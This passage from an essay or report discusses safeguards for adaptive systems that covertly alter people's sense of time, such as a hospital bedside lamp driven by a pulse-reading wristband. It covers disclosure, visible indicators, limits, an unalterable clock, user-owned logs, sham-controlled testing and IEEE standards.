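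*Deceived by Immersion* reviews 13 papers on deceptive design in extended reality, eight of which suggest countermeasures. One countermeasure concerns services that rebuild a customer's memories in virtual reality. A company could change the brand of champagne in a reconstructed wedding, and the couple might later remember drinking it. Under this proposal, the company would get consent, disclose that the scene may contain changes, and mark the items that differ. Similarly, an experience-altering system could tell users after each session what it had changed, giving them a chance to correct any mistaken beliefs they had picked up.

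It is still unknown whether telling users about an adaptive system makes it less effective, though Lee and colleagues' slow vibration lowered heart rate in people who knew the study's aims.

Disclosure can also fail when people have no real alternative. *Deceived by Immersion* recommends teaching users to recognise manipulation, but cites research finding that people who recognised it were often resigned to it because they depended on the service. Education would do little for a patient who believed that refusing the lamp meant losing the bed by the window.

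### A sign that the system is on

In *Policy and Practice Recommendations for Augmented and Mixed Reality*, Colburn, Macpherson and colleagues present the conclusions of a University of Glasgow project that ended in 2023. They want developers to mark virtual objects so that people can tell them from real ones. They also want users to know who chose the virtual content they see and to have access to the profiles used to select it.

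They recognise that a visible mark can spoil an illusion people want, for instance in a game or a work of art, so they propose letting users, but not developers, switch the marks off. This would mean building the marks into the device's firmware, the basic software that controls its hardware, where application developers can't easily interfere with them.

These recommendations address the risk of mistaking virtual objects for real ones. The pulsing lamp above a workbench is real, so marking virtual objects wouldn't reveal what the lamp does. It would need a different sign, such as a small green light that stays on whenever modulation is active.

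Laptop cameras already have lights like this, and their record is mixed. In 2013 Matthew Brocker and Stephen Checkoway showed that they could rewrite the camera's firmware in some older MacBooks to turn on the camera without its warning light. Wiring the light to the stimulator's power supply would be safer, because the stimulator couldn't then run without powering the light.

People also overlook such lights. In a 2015 experiment by Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues, 45 per cent of people noticed the camera light while working on the computer, and only 5 per cent did while doing a task on paper in front of the computer. People noticed a larger symbol on the screen much more often. An operator could also distract people on purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that a headset's controllers could rumble to draw attention away from a notice, or that lighting in the room could hide part of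 it.

The obvious remedy is a more prominent sign. A steady sign would remind the patient of the stimulus, and perhaps of the time, much less than one that flashed with every pulse of the lamp.

Piumsomboon describes a useful compromise from XAIR, a framework for explaining AI decisions in augmented reality. Because people wearing headsets have little attention to spare, XAIR makes explanations available on request by default. They appear automatically only if the user has enough attention to spare and there is a special reason, such as when the user seems confused or the system is uncertain. A patient could therefore touch the green light to learn what the lamp was doing, and would otherwise get an explanation only if something unusual happened. People who never noticed the light would still need another reminder, which is a good reason for the system to switch itself off after an agreed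 period.

### Limits on strength and duration

A limit on the total correction protects people when the system misreads them. Suppose again that time feels 8 units too slow, but a faulty loop gets the direction of every reading wrong. Its corrections increase the deviation to 12, 18 and then 27. A limit of 4 units would stop the deviation at 12, but it would also prevent a working loop from reducing the deviation below 4.

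Another rule would switch the system off if two corrections in a row left the reading further from its target. This rule would stop the faulty loop at 18 without restricting a loop that was helping. Because today's readings are so noisy, however, it would also switch off a working loop fairly often. A designer could reasonably use both rules and accept some unnecessary stops.

Some devices already limit the stimulus they deliver. The Apple Watch taps that Zhao and colleagues tested on drinkers never exceeded 65 a minute. But capping the tap rate or brightness doesn't limit what a person feels, because the same stimulus affects people differently. Light that one patient hardly notices could give another a headache.

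Limits on duration are harder to set, since nobody has studied months of daily use. Any figure would be a guess, so an operator should start with short sessions and lengthen them only after checking for ill effects. A limit on each session isn't enough by itself, because an employer could still run the lamp for eight one-hour sessions a day.

### A true clock

An accurate clock prevents an altered sense of time from becoming a false belief about what time it is. The modulation software should be unable to change this clock. On a ward, the clock could take its time from the hospital's central system. In a headset, it could run in the firmware, alongside the indicator that modulation is on. Patients should also be able to keep their own phones and watches so they can check the hospital's clock.

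The main objection is that the clock would undo the system's work. It would undo part of that work, because it would remove nearly all of the patient's false belief about the time. If a lamp makes time feel 15 per cent shorter, a patient might be wrong about the time by 27 minutes after three hours without a clock. A patient who looks at a clock every 20 minutes corrects the estimate each time, so the error never exceeds 3 minutes.

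The feeling that time is passing quickly may persist even when people know the correct time. They can know that it is four o'clock and still be surprised that it is so late. Kaduk's robot experiments also suggest that correcting people's estimate of the time needn't remove the feeling, which is what matters to a bored patient.

A clock might also weaken the feeling by drawing attention to time. Under the attentional gate model, a patient who kept watching the minutes would find the afternoon longer. The designer could put a plain clock with no second hand at the edge of the patient's view, so that it was easy to check but also easy to ignore. The clock's effect is a guess from theory. To test it, researchers could run the same stimulus with and without a clock, and ask people both how long the afternoon lasted and how fast it went.

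### Logs and body data

A log lets people connect what the system did with how they felt. A worker who is irritable every day at four could check whether the lamp had been active since three. An entry might read: "14:05. Light slowed because your pulse suggested boredom. Strength 2 of 5." The log should also record any change to the goal and who made it. A separate part of the system should write the log, so that a fault in the modulation software can't erase the evidence.

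Few people would read a log every day, but they could consult it when something went wrong. The log would also record when someone was bored or anxious, which an employer might want to know. It should therefore belong to the user, who could choose whether to show it to a doctor or a union.

A wristband that controls a lamp could analyse the wearer's pulse itself, send the lamp only an instruction to speed up or slow down, and delete the original signal. This would keep heart data out of the operator's computers, but the instructions could still reveal the wearer's state. If the lamp slows down only when a worker is bored, anyone with a record of its behaviour can tell when the worker was bored. The instructions therefore also have to stay between the wristband and the lamp.

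A design that never sends users' data protects it better than a written promise does. *Deceived by Immersion* cites an analysis of Oculus virtual reality headsets in which 70 per cent of data flows were not properly disclosed, and 69 per cent served purposes unrelated to the device's main function. The review recommends that users opt in to data sharing rather than opt out, and get clear instructions for withdrawing consent.

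One countermeasure in the review conflicts with this safeguard. Some researchers suggest using physiological sensors and intelligent software to detect attempts to change people's behaviour or preferences. Such a system might catch a store exploiting a tired shopper, but it would have to measure the shopper to do so. It would make sense only if it ran on the shopper's own device and reported to nobody else.

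### Testing against a sham

Of the safeguards, testing against a sham has the best evidence, because it has already changed what researchers concluded about the simulated eye implant and the responsive stars.

If the system is sold as a product, someone other than the seller should test it and choose in advance which outcomes to measure, including harms. The test should include a group of people who know exactly what the system does, to show whether it works better when its workings are secret.

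Patients could also test a system on themselves, but this would settle only part of the question. Suppose a patient stays for 42 days, has the lamp on for a random half of the afternoons, and rates how fast each one passed from 0 to 100. If the ratings vary by about 20 points from day to day (the standard deviation), the smallest difference the patient would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is:

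2.8 × 20 × √(2/21) ≈ 17 points

This is enough to show whether the lamp makes a large difference, but not whether the sensors help, because the real loop in the longer star experiment did only 3 points better than its sham. Detecting a difference that small would take about 700 afternoons with each version, which 34 patients could provide by each spending 21 afternoons with the loop and 21 with the recording.

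A trial's results can also go out of date, because software that keeps learning may behave differently a month later. The operator would have to freeze the software or test it again after each major change.

### IEEE's guidance and standards

*Ethically Aligned Design*, published by the engineering and standards association IEEE, generally accepts deception by systems that detect or respond to emotions if it benefits the person deceived and not the system itself. It mentions search and rescue and the care of children and older people. The designer has to give a reasonable justification, which an outside authority such as a regulator should certify. On nudging by governments, the guidance also calls for openness about who is meant to benefit and whether the nudging involves deception or manipulation.

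Outside certification is better than letting the developer decide. But the condition about benefit doesn't cover the most likely conflict of interest, which comes from the interests of the employer who bought the lamp. A regulator would also need evidence that the honest version doesn't work, which a written justification alone can't provide.

The standard most relevant to covert modulation, IEEE's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, was approved as a project in June 2017 and was still a draft in August 2026. The original description defined nudges as overt or hidden attempts to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. The newer *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging* covers systems that "adaptively influence behavior by subtle means" and refers to influence on behaviour and decisions. If the final text keeps that wording, it might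 not cover a system that changes only how a user feels.

The draft would require organisations to document that they had taken adequate steps against harm. This would help inspectors, but a company could have complete documentation and still have an off switch that does not work.

IEEE's *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024) gives guidance on systems that imitate aspects of human empathy. According to its working group, the standard covers systems that identify, measure or respond to emotions and cognitive states, so it would probably apply to a loop that detects boredom. The *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026) extends the standard to general-purpose AI sold as a companion or partner, a category that does not include a bedside lamp.

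Companies can normally ignore such standards unless a law or contract requires them. *Do We Need Responsible XR?* (McGill, O'Hagan and colleagues, 2025) suggests "perceptual rights" that would limit how others may alter what people perceive. One of its concerns is closed loops, such as a system that reads brain activity in a scanner and generates images meant to produce a chosen mental state. It warns that everyday glasses with the same ability would be a "perfect" manipulation machine. That danger is not close, because glasses can't do what a hospital brain scanner does. The proposal is only a few pages long and doesn't define the rights. But a right to an unaltered view, or to an accurate clock, would protect people even if the operator didn't want to offer either.

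### The hospital system with every safeguard

Suppose a patient with a broken pelvis has to spend six weeks in bed, and the hospital offers a lamp and headphones that are meant to make the afternoons pass faster. The full design might look like this:

- **Before use:** A nurse explains the system in the morning and comes back for an answer the next day. The explanation includes the wristband, the possible ill effects and any benefit to the hospital.
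- **Goal:** The system is off until the patient chooses a goal. The patient picks "make the time pass faster" and excludes visits.
- **Limits:** It runs for at most three hours a day, with fixed limits on brightness, volume and speed, and never flashes quickly. It switches off if two corrections in a row make the reading worse, and ends after a week unless the patient renews it on a morning when it is off.
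- **Sign and clock:** A green light stays on while the system is active, and touching it brings up an explanation. An ordinary clock hangs beside the window.
- **Override:** A switch by the patient's hand cuts the power to the lamp, the headphones and the wristband. Nurses can use it too.
- **Log and data:** The patient can read what the system did each day. The readings stay in the wristband, which deletes them every evening, and the hospital's medical monitors remain separate.
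- **Testing:** An independent team compares the loop with a recording, a fixed programme and no stimulation.

Some of these safeguards conflict. The green light shows patients which afternoons have no stimulation, so their expectations could affect the comparison. The log would also show whether the lamp had followed the patient's pulse or a recording. Patients could agree not to learn this until the trial ended, while the log still showed when the lamp was on and how strong it was. The team would also need some of the data that the wristband normally deletes, and should ask patients for it separately.

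The system would no longer produce any benefit that depended on a false clock, a lie about the patient's pulse or the patient not knowing that the lamp existed. The patient could still feel that the afternoon went quickly, and could still enjoy the music and gentle light. If that feeling of speed amounted to 15 per cent of a three-hour afternoon, the patient would gain 27 minutes a day. With the system off for two visiting days a week, the gain would total 13.5 hours over the six weeks, or about 2 per cent of the patient's waking time.

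Even that estimate is optimistic, because no experiment has shown such an effect over an afternoon, let alone six weeks. Most of any effect may come from the music, though the switch might help a little if, as Spapé and colleagues suspect, feeling in control makes time pass faster.

If the trial found that the recording worked as well as the loop, the hospital could keep the lamp, headphones, switch and clock but remove the wristband, so there would be no body data to protect.
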